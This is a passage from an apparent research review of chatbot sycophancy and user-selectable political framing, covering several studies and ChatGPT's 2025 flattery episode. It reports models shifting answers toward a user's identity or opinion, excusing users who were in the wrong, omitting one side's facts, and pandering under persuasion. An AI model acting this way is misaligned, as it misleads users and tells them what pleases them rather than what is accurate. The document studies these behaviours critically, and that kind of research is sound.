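| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Kimi's negative figure means that its answers moved away from whatever opinion the user expressed. A test that used only opinions would have rated Kimi as resistant to sycophancy, although its answers were among the most easily changed by a description of the user.

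When the user gave both an identity and an opinion, almost every model moved in the direction of the opinion, so a stated opinion usually outweighs a conflicting identity. The average shift was about as large as the bigger of the two separate shifts, and well short of their sum. But when a user described as a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, GPT-OSS-120B moved 6.8 points to the right and Kimi 6.9. Kimi's shift is weaker evidence that identity outweighed opinion, because a left-leaning opinion pushed it to the right even without an identity. The panel's scores also agreed less closely in these combined tests, so the figures are rough. Still, a conservative who tells such a model that they favour stricter air quality rules could get the standard conservative answer.

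The panel also marked whether each answer omitted one side's facts. It found omissions in 9 percent of answers when the prompt gave neither the user's identity nor an opinion, 20 percent with an identity, 28 percent with an opinion and 39 percent with both. Identity moved every model's position but caused fewer visible omissions than opinion did. Fu and colleagues conclude that sycophancy toward a user's identity is harder to detect, particularly for a user who has expressed no preference and has no reason to look for a slant.

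Their prompt probably encouraged tailoring. It presented the background as that of the user the model was writing for, and instructed the model not to mention it. The description also summarised the group's demographic and political profile instead of just naming the group. This is more like an application inserting a memory profile than a user mentioning her politics in passing. The scores are also approximate, because the panel's ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with people's on 100 answers from the combined tests.

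The most useful part of the study for requested perspectives is a further test on five of the models. The researchers gave each model a left, centrist or right political persona, then varied the user's identity and opinion as before. The assigned persona accounted for roughly 11 to 25 percent of the variation in where the model's answers fell, but at most 1.3 percent of the variation in how far the user's identity and opinion moved them.

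Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's answer on rent caps scores −1 and a conservative user pulls it to +2. With a left-wing persona, the model's answer might start at −5, but the same user would still pull it about 3 points, to −2. The persona would move the answer left without reducing the user's effect on it. A landlord who asks for the tenants' case to prepare for a public meeting might therefore get a milder version than a tenant would. The test doesn't show this directly, because the researchers scored political position, not the quality of the argument. Kunkel and colleagues' comparison of "You are" and "I am" prompts on environmental questions also suggests that models don't reliably respond more to an assigned role than to a self-description.

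### Two weeks of real conversations

Fu and colleagues invented users with clear political profiles. Real users' politics may be hard to guess from their questions about coursework, recipes and broken software. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected conversations from 38 students at 11 US colleges. For two weeks, each student put everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, all in one continuous conversation. The students averaged 90 queries each, and the average conversation was about 34,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). Seventeen students described themselves as liberal or very liberal, 10 as moderate and 11 as conservative or very conservative.

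The researchers then measured both kinds of sycophancy. For agreement sycophancy, they took ten Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, like the posts in Zhao and colleagues' tests. They rewrote each as a general scenario that any student might describe, ending in a question such as "Was I wrong?" Five models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation, or with a memory profile distilled from that conversation. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted one as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Its judgments matched those of the majority of three human judges on 81.5 percent of a sample of 300 answers.

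| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

The changes are in percentage points and come from a regression that allows for differences between scenarios and students. With a memory profile, Gemini excused the user in about 75 percent of its answers, up from about 30 percent. GPT 4.1 Mini's increase looks modest partly because it started at 73 percent.

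The memory profile had the larger effect on three of the models, although it is much shorter than the conversation it summarises. One likely reason is that the researchers supplied the profile with a prompt telling the model to personalise its answer, and they suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student. How well a model understood a student's personality did not significantly affect its agreement sycophancy. Unrelated conversations, made up of factual and writing tasks from a public dataset, also raised agreement sycophancy, by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. A long context may therefore make some models more agreeable whatever it contains. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because long contexts often made it produce gibberish and the researchers had to discard more than a third of its student conversations.

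Perspective sycophancy needed a different test because only the students could judge whether an answer matched their views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained "one policy the US government could implement" on topics such as healthcare, immigration and taxes, once with the student's conversation as context and once without. This tests framing well because a model can describe either a public insurance scheme or a price transparency law without stating anything false. The students saw the two answers together in random order and rated each from 1 (very dissimilar to their political views) to 4 (very similar).

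Adding the conversation made no significant difference on average. But the models had also described each student's politics, and students rated those descriptions from −2 (very inaccurate) to +2 (very accurate), with 0 if the model made no guess. For each extra point of accuracy, the conversation raised the similarity rating by 0.20 for Claude and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 4.1 Mini's description was at least somewhat accurate for 71 percent of students, and Claude's for 45 percent. Two weeks of mostly apolitical questions therefore often gave a model enough information to shift its answers toward the student's views.

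The effect is small, and some of it may not be sycophancy. The rating measures how well an answer fits the student's views, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that when that fit becomes excessive is a value judgement. GPT 4.1 Mini's answers averaged 3.22 out of 4 without context, so they had little room to rise. Students gave the two answers different ratings 48 percent of the time, but the study had no pairs in which both answers lacked context, so some of those differences could be variation between attempts.

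Thirty-eight students are also too few to show whether the effect differs between liberals and conservatives, or which conversation topics cause it. Students probably use chatbots differently from retired people, and most people's chat histories cover more than two weeks. The researchers couldn't test the memory features in commercial products because developers don't offer them through the interface that researchers use. The memory profile they built themselves shows the effect of a simple version, but the figures don't transfer directly to ChatGPT or Gemini as people use them.

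### Whose profile it is

One way to test whether it matters that a model knows the user is to give it somebody else's profile. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, late 2026), a study by Meta researchers, did this with 14 models and 3,298 messages written for 953 synthetic personas.

The researchers also used a stricter measure, since agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. They labelled each message by whether its claim was, for instance, refuted, contested or beyond outside verification. An automated grader then counted only inappropriate agreement, where the model failed to challenge a claim that called for correction. Agreement would count if a landlord claimed that rent control had emptied every building in San Francisco, but not if he claimed that it had reduced the supply of rental housing there. The grader matched the human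 verdict on about 92 percent of 299 examples.

Each model received the same messages after different kinds of context. The changes below are in percentage points, compared with no context.

| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile, immediately before | +6.97 |
| The user's profile, then a long conversation in the same persona | +3.53 |
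| The user's profile, then a long conversation about maths and science | +2.42 |
| A long conversation in a persona, with no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Another person's profile | little change |
| A long conversation about maths and science | −1.45 |

The user's own profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Another person's profile had little effect, so biographical text alone doesn't explain the increase. The profile had much less influence when 32,000 tokens of conversation separated it from the message. A product that inserts a memory profile just before each question therefore puts it where it increases inappropriate agreement the most.

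This seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' finding that understanding the student made no difference to agreement sycophancy. The difference probably comes from the questions. Jain and colleagues removed personal details from their scenarios so that any student could have asked them, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to draw agreement from one particular persona. The content of a profile can only matter if it bears on the question. Because the messages were written to draw agreement, the 6.97 points are a stress-test result, and the researchers caution that the figure doesn't estimate how often real users with patchy stored memories get bad agreement. The two studies' results also differ on unrelated text, which made several models more agreeable in one and slightly less agreeable in the other.

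Users' openness to disagreement made a larger difference than the profile. Without any context, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 percent of messages that signalled little openness and 14.0 percent of those that signalled a lot.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for the source of the behaviour in training. A common explanation is that people rate flattering answers highly and models learn from the ratings. In three public datasets of such ratings, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. But on moral or interpersonal claims that the grader had labelled invalid, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the answer they prefer, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters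 in five countries to capture differing values. Models can therefore learn flattery from ratings, but this depends on who the raters are and what they are asked.

Automated scoring is another possible source of sycophancy. The researchers had Claude Opus write grading rules for 20 admirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on rules that promoted these values agreed inappropriately with 39.9 percent of messages on average, compared with 36.9 percent when the rules promoted the opposite values. The researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause trouble. When they picked 20 values at random, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows one way sycophancy could enter a model, but not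 that it entered any commercial model this way. Such side effects are hard to predict, as Zhao and colleagues also found when training on a group's opinions shifted sycophancy in mixed directions.

### Arguing with ChatGPT and Grok

All the experiments so far, except the one on ChatGPT's settings, gave models a context that the researchers had assembled. In *AI Pandering* (2026), a March preprint that had not been peer reviewed, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues let the context build up through conversation. They had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play users with five political outlooks, from the populist right to the anti-establishment left, and three manners: confrontational, curious and sympathetic. These simulated users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with ChatGPT and Grok without stating their ideology.

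The chatbots moved towards the user's initial viewpoint in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to liberal and conservative users, and sometimes encouraged users to act on their views. The pandering was strongest towards users with extreme views, and stronger towards confrontational users. Confrontational users almost never moved towards the chatbot's position, so compromise by the simulated users doesn't explain the convergence.

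However, 60 to 90 percent isn't a rate of sycophancy. The researchers told each simulated user to persuade the chatbot, and to end the conversation with a codeword once it judged that it had succeeded. If the percentage is based on those codewords, it measures how often the simulated users judged that they had succeeded. Some of the agreement was also justified by the evidence, since the centrist persona held that vaccines are broadly safe and that US elections are generally secure. A model may also give way after a long argument because some of the points were reasonable. That the chatbots moved towards users with opposing views is better evidence of pandering than the size of the percentage.

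The questions the researchers asked after each conversation are more informative because they were identical for every user. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave an explicit no in about 60 to 70 percent of its answers to users on the populist right, and in more than 85 percent of its answers to centrists and liberals. Grok's figures ranged from about 65 to 75 percent. The less explicit answers typically acknowledged "concerns" before reporting that investigations had found no evidence, or stated that there was no credible evidence of widespread fraud. These answers are accurate but leave more room for doubt than an explicit no.

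ChatGPT answered no to practically everyone who asked whether vaccines do more harm than good. The user's politics and manner had little effect on what the chatbots named as the main cause of global warming. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that the chatbots hedge when the question leaves room for it. If so, sycophancy rarely changes answers about settled facts and mainly affects framing, through emphasis, choice of sources and expressed confidence.

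Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound because their simulated users expressed their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do. GPT-4o could usually distinguish liberal from conservative users by their opening statements alone. One vague question about voter registration would reveal much less about a person's politics.

### When fitting the answer to the person is good service

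A good adviser tells clients different things when their circumstances change what is useful to them, and this isn't sycophancy. A tenant who asks how a rent cap would affect her needs to know whether her building is old enough to be covered, while a landlord needs to know whether he could still recover the cost of a new roof. But if both ask whether the city should cap rents, their circumstances don't change how a cap would affect the supply of housing. A model that mentions the loss of rental homes only to the landlord is changing its answer based on who is asking, even though that has no bearing on the question.

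One test for sycophancy is to have a tenant and a landlord ask the model the same question, then check whether any difference in its answers would make sense to both of them if they compared answers. A difference about the roof would make sense to both, but leaving a fact about housing supply out of one answer would not.

It is harder to judge whether an answer is sycophantic when it adapts to a user's values than when it adapts to her circumstances. Suppose a user has told the assistant that she cares most about people trying to move to the city. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want models to respect genuine preferences, and a recommendation that gives newcomers more weight does that. Jain and colleagues are more cautious about politics and want models to recognise a user's views but also introduce others when appropriate. The two positions are compatible if the model uses her values to weigh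 the facts but not to choose which ones she sees. She could then get a recommendation against the cap and still learn that San Francisco's extension of rent control kept more tenants in the city.

This rule has a drawback, because short answers have to leave things out and the user's values are an obvious guide to what to keep. Fortune quotes the MIT researchers who studied chatbots' answers about elections describing the same trade-off between responding helpfully to users' direction and remaining neutral. A model that ignored everything it knew about its users would avoid this kind of sycophancy, but it would be a worse assistant for most of their questions.

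A user who asks for the free-market case has allowed the model to select facts that support it, but hasn't asked it to agree with her mistakes. If she wrongly adds that Oregon's rent cap applies to every building in the state, the model should correct her within the free-market answer. Similarly, someone who has chosen a warm manner and asks "Was I wrong?" has asked for a kind delivery, not a more favourable verdict. Some users write instructions against flattery because they want a frank verdict.

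Fu and colleagues' test of assigned personas suggests that a model still adjusts a requested perspective to what the system knows about the user. This matters most to people who ask for a view they oppose, which is the use of these settings that Mill would have liked best. An assistant could leave the memory profile out of the model's input whenever the user asks for a named perspective. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose something similar for questions that call for factual correction, though the system would first have to recognise such questions.

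A user who types "I am a conservative" into the settings box may want conservative answers, or she may want the assistant to stop explaining what conservatives believe. Ignoring the line could frustrate her, and acting on it could slant her answers without her knowledge. The simplest remedy is for the product to ask her once, when she saves the text, whether she wants answers from that perspective or only wants the assistant to know hers. Separate boxes for the two would also work. Jain and colleagues suggest letting users control how much an assistant personalises its answers, and showing them which remembered details it used. Those controls would help with guesses the system makes later, but when a user describes herself in the settings box, the product can ask what she wants while she is still there.

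## Which perspectives people choose and how many keep the default

Companies don't seem to have published how many users write anything in the settings box, and no study of usage logs or representative survey appears to give the figure either. Simo wrote that "power users" want much finer control than the many people who prefer a simple menu, but she didn't say how large either group is.

OpenAI has said that its Nerdy preset accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses, which is the closest figure to a share of users who choose a perspective. Because it is a share of responses, heavy users count for more. If people who chose Nerdy sent twice as many messages each as other users, they made up about 1.3 percent of users. Other presets may have been more popular, so estimating the total for all presets by multiplying Nerdy's share by the number of presets would be guesswork. Nerdy also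 changes only the manner of an answer, so even an exact count of its users wouldn't show how many people ask for a political or moral perspective.

The share of users who choose a perspective could also be low overall but high among those who have a use for the setting. Someone who asks only for recipes has no reason to choose a perspective on rent caps. In *AI’s Political Architecture*, Hall estimates from a survey that one in five Americans asks ChatGPT about politics. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that about one in eight voters turned to chatbots for answers around the 2024 general election. If one in five users asked about politics and 5 percent of all users had saved a political perspective, that 5 percent could be a quarter of those who ask about politics.

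### When the software chose the model

OpenAI has released figures on a different choice, which model to use. Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, generally had to select one from a menu. GPT-5, released in August 2025, added a router that automatically sends some questions to a reasoning model. On 10 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reported that the share of users on reasoning models each day had risen from less than 1 percent to 7 percent among free users and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, took the pre-GPT-5 figures as a sign that few people had used the old menu to switch from GPT-4o.

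The figures fit a strong default effect, since even among paying customers only about one in 14 had used a reasoning model on a given day. But a daily figure understates how many people ever made the choice, because someone who switched once a week would count on only one day in seven. The comparison also spans the launch of a new model, when people try things out. According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI now gives all GPT-5 users more reasoning power* (2025), Altman gave the figures to explain why OpenAI was raising its limits on reasoning use. Such limits restrict what people can choose. He also did not separate users whom the router had switched to reasoning from users who had asked for it themselves.

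Some people may also have avoided reasoning models on purpose. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* notes that these models can take minutes to answer and that most users don't want to wait. OpenAI had added an "Answer now" button that cuts the reasoning short. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that in December 2025 the company ended automatic switching for users on its free and cheap Go plans and made the faster GPT-5.2 Instant their default. Altman's August figures predate this change, so they don't include the share of those users who then chose reasoning themselves, which would help show whether inertia or impatience kept people from using it.

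Changing perspective doesn't make users wait longer for an answer, and people may care more about politics than about models, so more of them might switch perspectives than switch models. But a wrong answer to a maths problem gives users a reason to look for a better model, while they may not notice that an answer about rents is slanted.

### Defaults outside chatbots

Research on other products and policies gives a better idea of how strong defaults can be. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Such studies typically compare people who must act to get an option with people who must act to avoid it. On average, making an option the default moved choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.53 to 0.83). By a common conversion, if 30 percent of people would choose an option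 themselves, about 60 percent would end up with it if it were the default.

Results varied widely around that average. Most of the studies found that more people chose an option when it was the default, several found no significant effect, and two found that fewer people chose it. Defaults had more effect on consumer choices than on environmental ones. They also had more effect when people saw the default as a recommendation from whoever had set it, or as something they already had.

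Both of those conditions could easily hold in a chatbot. A user may assume that the default answer on rent caps is what the company considers fair, and regular users come to think of an assistant's usual manner as theirs. Unlike in most of the settings in such studies, nobody asks chatbot users to choose. An employee who keeps the default pension plan has at least received a form, but a ChatGPT user may not know that they could choose a perspective. This should make users less likely to change the default.

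Users can leave the default frame without changing any settings by typing a few words in any message, and they may do so by accident. The question "Why do landlords get away with this?" contains a frame, and a model that adapts to its user may answer within it. The share of people who never change the settings is therefore higher than the share who always read the default frame.

The 0.68 also measures how far a default moves choices, not how many people keep it. If 95 percent of users kept a balanced default, most of them might have picked it anyway. To measure the effect in a chatbot, a company could randomly assign new users different default perspectives, tell them so, and count how many switched from each.

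### One default for everyone

GPT-4o was the standard model in ChatGPT in April 2025, so an update to it that month changed the default for a very large group of people. OpenAI soon withdrew the update because it made the model too agreeable. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* recounts reports from users and researchers that the model often echoed people's assumptions and moods when it should have challenged them.

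The update changed the model's parameters, so it reached everyone who used the model, including people who had written "don't flatter me" in their settings. Public complaints brought the old behaviour back, which individual settings could not do, and it came back for everyone, including anybody who had liked the new behaviour.

OpenAI said in a published explanation that it would rely less on short-term feedback. If approval of single replies had helped make the model flattering, then users had in effect rewarded behaviour that other users, or the same users a week later, rejected. A company could make the same mistake if it judged perspectives by people's immediate approval of replies.

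OpenAI also told users in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that they would be able to pick from several default personalities, and the first four presets followed in August. Offering presets is a reasonable response to a manner that some people like and others can't stand, but people who never open the menu still get whatever the company changes next. In May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), OpenAI began moving all ChatGPT users to GPT-5.5 Instant, which it described as more accurate and more personal, with fewer gratuitous emoji. Paying users could keep the previous model for three months.

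Users forced OpenAI to correct ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 because it was obvious in their own conversations. If an update had instead given landlords' arguments slightly more space, no single reader could have noticed the change, and OpenAI would probably have received few complaints.

### What people like when asked

The best evidence on which slant people want comes from a survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers. Harrison reports that people perceived nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the questions. Republicans perceived this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived it in the models of seven.

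Hall then compared people's quality ratings for answers with different slants. Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats rated Democratic-slanted answers higher than the other two groups did. But all three groups gave much higher ratings to answers without a slant. On the death penalty, for example, a model from Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, while one of Google's gave strong arguments from both sides and concluded that there was no consensus.

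These ratings may exaggerate how much people value neutrality, because readers' perceptions also determined which answers counted as neutral. Democrats saw less left-wing slant than Republicans did in the same models. A reader who agrees with an answer may be more likely to call it neutral, and will probably also think it is good. In a further experiment that is less open to this objection, the same researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance. People found the resulting answers less biased and better in quality, trusted them more, and were more likely to consider using the model.

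The survey supports a neutral default but provides little evidence of demand for alternatives. Respondents judged answers to plain questions, and someone who prefers a balanced answer to "Should the United States abolish the death penalty?" may still want the abolitionist case when preparing for a debate. Respondents also rated answers on request rather than choosing an assistant to use for a month.

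Hall suspects that people's considered judgements differ from what they enjoy in the moment. He refers to research suggesting that users prefer chatbots that share their political views even though these leave them less informed, but he doesn't name the researchers or describe their methods. It matters, for example, whether participants could have picked a neutral chatbot, and whether "less informed" meant that they knew fewer facts or had only seen fewer arguments. Until someone can check those details, the claim is little more than a reason to run the experiment. UK AISI's finding that people learned about as much on political issues from chatbots as from search engines doesn't confirm or refute the claim, because it concerns chatbots in general and not like-minded ones.

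Evidence on flattery also seems to conflict with the survey. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic chatbots validated users almost 50 percent more than people judging the same situations did, and users consistently trusted and preferred those chatbots. But people may want different things from an answer about themselves and an answer about policy. For example, a user who asks whether she treated her sister badly has more to gain from hearing that she didn't than a survey respondent has from reading an answer about school vouchers that she agrees with.

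### What people pick

*In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo* comes closer to observing choices. It describes three online studies of political conversations with ChatGPT. The studies differed in how much participants could choose.

| Participants | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 508 and 533, in two samples | Wrote their own prompts | Limited evidence of selective exposure, and none of avoiding opposing information |
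| 970 | Read answers that agreed with their views, disagreed or gave both sides | Found disagreeing answers least credible, and sought more agreeing information after them |
| 495 | Selected arguments from previews of ChatGPT's answers | Selected more that agreed with them than disagreed |

People who picked from previews showed clear selective exposure, while people who wrote their own prompts showed little. A menu of perspectives is more like the previews. Someone who types "Should our city cap rents?" may not be thinking about sides, but may look for her own when she sees a list with "tenants' rights" and "free market" on it. If so, Hall's menu could bring out a preference that a blank box would not. But different people did each task, and the result may partly reflect measurement, since counting selections from a list is easier than judging whether a freely written prompt leans one way.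 Participants also selected some opposing arguments, so they weren't building strict echo chambers.

The experiment with 970 participants suggests that the default affects who leaves it. If people look for agreement after reading something that contradicts them, the users most likely to switch are those whom the default annoys. In the earlier calculation, where the default leaned slightly against rent caps, the 60 percent who switched split evenly between the two lenses. If two-thirds of them choose the tenants' lens instead, the average slant is:

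0.40 × 0.2 + 0.40 × (−0.4) + 0.20 × 0.6 = +0.04

With an even split, it was +0.14. Switching now offsets most of the default's lean, although the average gap between two users stays at about 0.42. This kind of correction would work only if users noticed the lean.

In the same project, participants with more intellectual humility (readiness to accept that they might be wrong) were more open to diverse information, whether or not it agreed with them. The need for cognitive closure, a desire for definite answers, was not consistently related to selective exposure. People who would use a menu to read opposing views may therefore be those already inclined to do so.

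### Balance as a selling point

*News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust of conspiracy believers* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment by Shreya Dubey and colleagues in which people who distrust mainstream news accepted a chatbot that carried it, even though it could contradict their views. The chatbot, Infobot, offered eight headlines about climate change. Four supported climate action, and four argued against it or called climate change a hoax. Participants clicked on a headline to read a short summary, and the headline then disappeared. They had to read at least four summaries.

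Among 177 US adults, those with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted Infobot more than those with weak ones and were more inclined to use such a tool again. Both groups opened similar numbers of mainstream and alternative articles. But the strong believers spent significantly less time reading the mainstream summaries than the alternative ones, so click counts alone would have made their reading look more balanced than it was.

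The researchers had selected these participants by their belief in conspiracies generally. The two groups did not differ significantly in whether they accepted human-caused warming, so it is unclear whether the believers were favouring their own side on climate. In a second study, the researchers selected 58 people by their beliefs about climate conspiracies, and the believers again trusted the chatbot more. That sample included only 23 believers, so the result is encouraging but imprecise.

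Everyone used the same balanced chatbot for a single session, so the experiment doesn't show that the balance caused the trust, or that people would choose Infobot over a feed that agreed with them. Dubey also worries that giving a hoax theory the same space as climate science may help to legitimise it. Believers in that theory may have liked Infobot because it treated their view as equal to the science. OpenAI's rule is that space should depend partly on evidence, so a default answer on climate would look less fair to them.

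The researchers suggest testing whether people become more willing to read opposing views when they can set the ratio of mainstream to alternative news. A slider for setting this ratio would be a kind of user-selectable framing, and the time people spent on each kind of news would show whether they read the views they had asked for.

### Choosing against flattery

Some users already choose settings that make an assistant less flattering. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on Reddit's ChatGPT forum. It estimated that about 8 percent of the discussion concerned prompts or instructions to reduce flattery.

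Some users had selected a preset or written custom instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge bad reasoning. One had saved a mode that made ChatGPT answer without offering more help. Another reported that replacing "You are" with "Be" in the instructions made the assistant sound like Amazon's Alexa. Others recommended specifying how the reply should begin, because forbidding a phrase seemed to encourage it. Some reworded their questions instead of changing the settings. A user who had felt ill after eating a banana advised asking about the food's benefits and drawbacks, because asking whether it was an allergen prompted ChatGPT to confirm the suspicion.

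Nobody tested whether these remedies worked. Some users found that customization made the model less intelligent and stopped using it for personal matters, while others skipped over the compliments or moved to a competitor. One user said new instructions got ChatGPT to push back, and in another comment praised Grok after switching to it.

Other users wanted the warmth. Sentiment about sycophancy or similar behaviour was positive in 9.96 percent of the discussion and negative in 9.46 percent. People dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health described validation as support they couldn't get elsewhere, and a self-described mental health practitioner defended GPT-4o's affirming manner. So when people can choose, some will choose flattery, or what looks like flattery to others. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should adapt agreeableness to the context rather than try to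 eliminate it.

The percentages are rough because the researchers counted keywords, and the 73 terms they used to find posts included "letter", "press" and "upset" as well as "flattery". The 8 percent is also a share of discussion on one forum, whose users are probably younger and more technically skilled than average, so it can't substitute for the missing figure on uptake. Users' memories may also be unreliable. One user praised the April release of GPT-4o as objective and blamed versions after May for being too agreeable, which is roughly the reverse of what OpenAI had acknowledged.

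### Why the measures disagree

Some of the conflict between what people say and what they pick comes from the options researchers gave them. Suppose most people like neutral answers best, answers on their own side second, and answers on the other side least. They will favour neutrality in a survey that includes all three, as they did for Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. If they can select only agreeing or disagreeing arguments, they will mostly pick the agreeing ones, as the 495 participants did. A company that offered "tenants' rights" and "free market" but no balanced option could therefore mistake users' second choice for a wish to hear one side.

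Other conflicts are probably real. A person can sincerely value balance when rating an answer for a researcher and still enjoy agreement at the end of a bad day. Similarly, the users who approved of flattering replies may have disliked the flattering model. Neither response is automatically the true preference, but a saved setting at least lets people choose when they are calm.

Forum posts add a further distortion because people choose whether to write them. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 users change their settings, 60 to reduce flattery and 40 to get more warmth. If 30 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second post about it, the forum will contain 18 posts against flattery and 2 in favour of warmth. The users who wanted less flattery make up 6 percent of all users and 60 percent of those who changed their settings, but they write 90 percent of the posts, so a reader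 would overestimate how many users want a blunter assistant.

Noshin and colleagues propose that an assistant periodically ask new users during their first weeks how they want it to respond, since people often can't describe their preferences until they have used a product. A company could include a balanced perspective among the options, vary which option comes first, and ask again a month later. It would then know how many people keep the default after learning that it is one of several options.

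## What reading a framed answer does to beliefs

Experiments suggest that framed answers change what readers believe, though usually only a little. People who read a slanted summary or talk to a slanted chatbot tend to shift their views towards the slant, even when the stated facts are correct. But most of these experiments assign participants a slant, so they measure its effect on people who didn't choose it.

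### Four versions of the same history

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) directly compared default framing with requested slants. The researchers recruited 1,912 people, sampled to resemble the US population, to read short summaries of two events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was the 1968 student protests that led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments.

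Each participant read one of four versions, assigned at random. The first came from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote the other three, which kept to the facts but differed in framing. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a "historian and teacher". For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions taken from survey data.

After each summary, participants answered questions about related current issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events. The last three columns below show differences from Wikipedia readers with the same ideology.

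| Summary | Average opinion | Effect on liberals | Effect on moderates | Effect on conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | not significant | not significant | −0.17 |

All three AI versions differed significantly from Wikipedia in the full sample. The default's effect of 0.1 points is equivalent to one reader in ten moving a full step on the scale while the other nine stay put. It equals 0.14 standard deviations, so a random reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54 times in 100. For the liberal summaries, the figure is about 58. Dolan (2026) reports in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* that Karell called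 the effects modest and was a little surprised to find any.

Compared with Wikipedia, the default summaries moved opinion in the same direction as the liberal ones, but about half as far. The conservative summaries moved it about as far as the default did, in the opposite direction. Switching from the default to the liberal summaries therefore changed average opinion by only 0.10 points, while switching to the conservative ones changed it by 0.21. This supports the argument that developers still have influence when users can choose a framing, because the default affected opinion about as much as the conservative slant that the researchers had requested.

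The evidence that the default summaries affected opinions is weaker than the evidence that the liberal ones did. The default summaries had no significant effect on liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect in each group. A small effect can be detectable in a full sample but not in smaller groups, though the liberal summaries moved all three groups. Wikipedia, which served as the benchmark, may also be slanted. GPT-4o's default summaries led to more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's, which would also be true if Wikipedia's were slightly conservative. Nobody answered the questions without reading a summary, so Wikipedia's own effect is unknown.

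The conservative summaries moved only conservatives' views, and the further analysis strongly supported the conclusion that they had no effect on liberals. Liberals may have resisted them, though conservatives did not resist the liberal summaries. Shu and colleagues suggest that the instruction to write conservatively conflicted with the model's lean and produced less effective text. If so, the conservative summaries resemble the badly written tenants' lens in the earlier calculation, which the default had diluted. Testing summaries written by conservative historians would help show whether weak text or liberals' resistance explains the lack of effect.

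Karell told Dolan that the team deliberately picked obscure events. He expected summaries of the September 11 attacks would have changed nothing, because people already hold firm views about them. The results may therefore apply better to someone who has never thought about rent caps than to a landlord or a tenants' organiser. In supplementary tests, GPT-4o's default summaries also leaned liberal on a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and anti-Black race riots. But the researchers tested the effect on readers for only two events and one model, which OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's standard model.

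### Chatbots with a hidden side

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had people talk to a chatbot instead of reading a fixed text. They assigned each of 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions produced the political slant, and participants weren't told about it. The average conversation had five exchanges.

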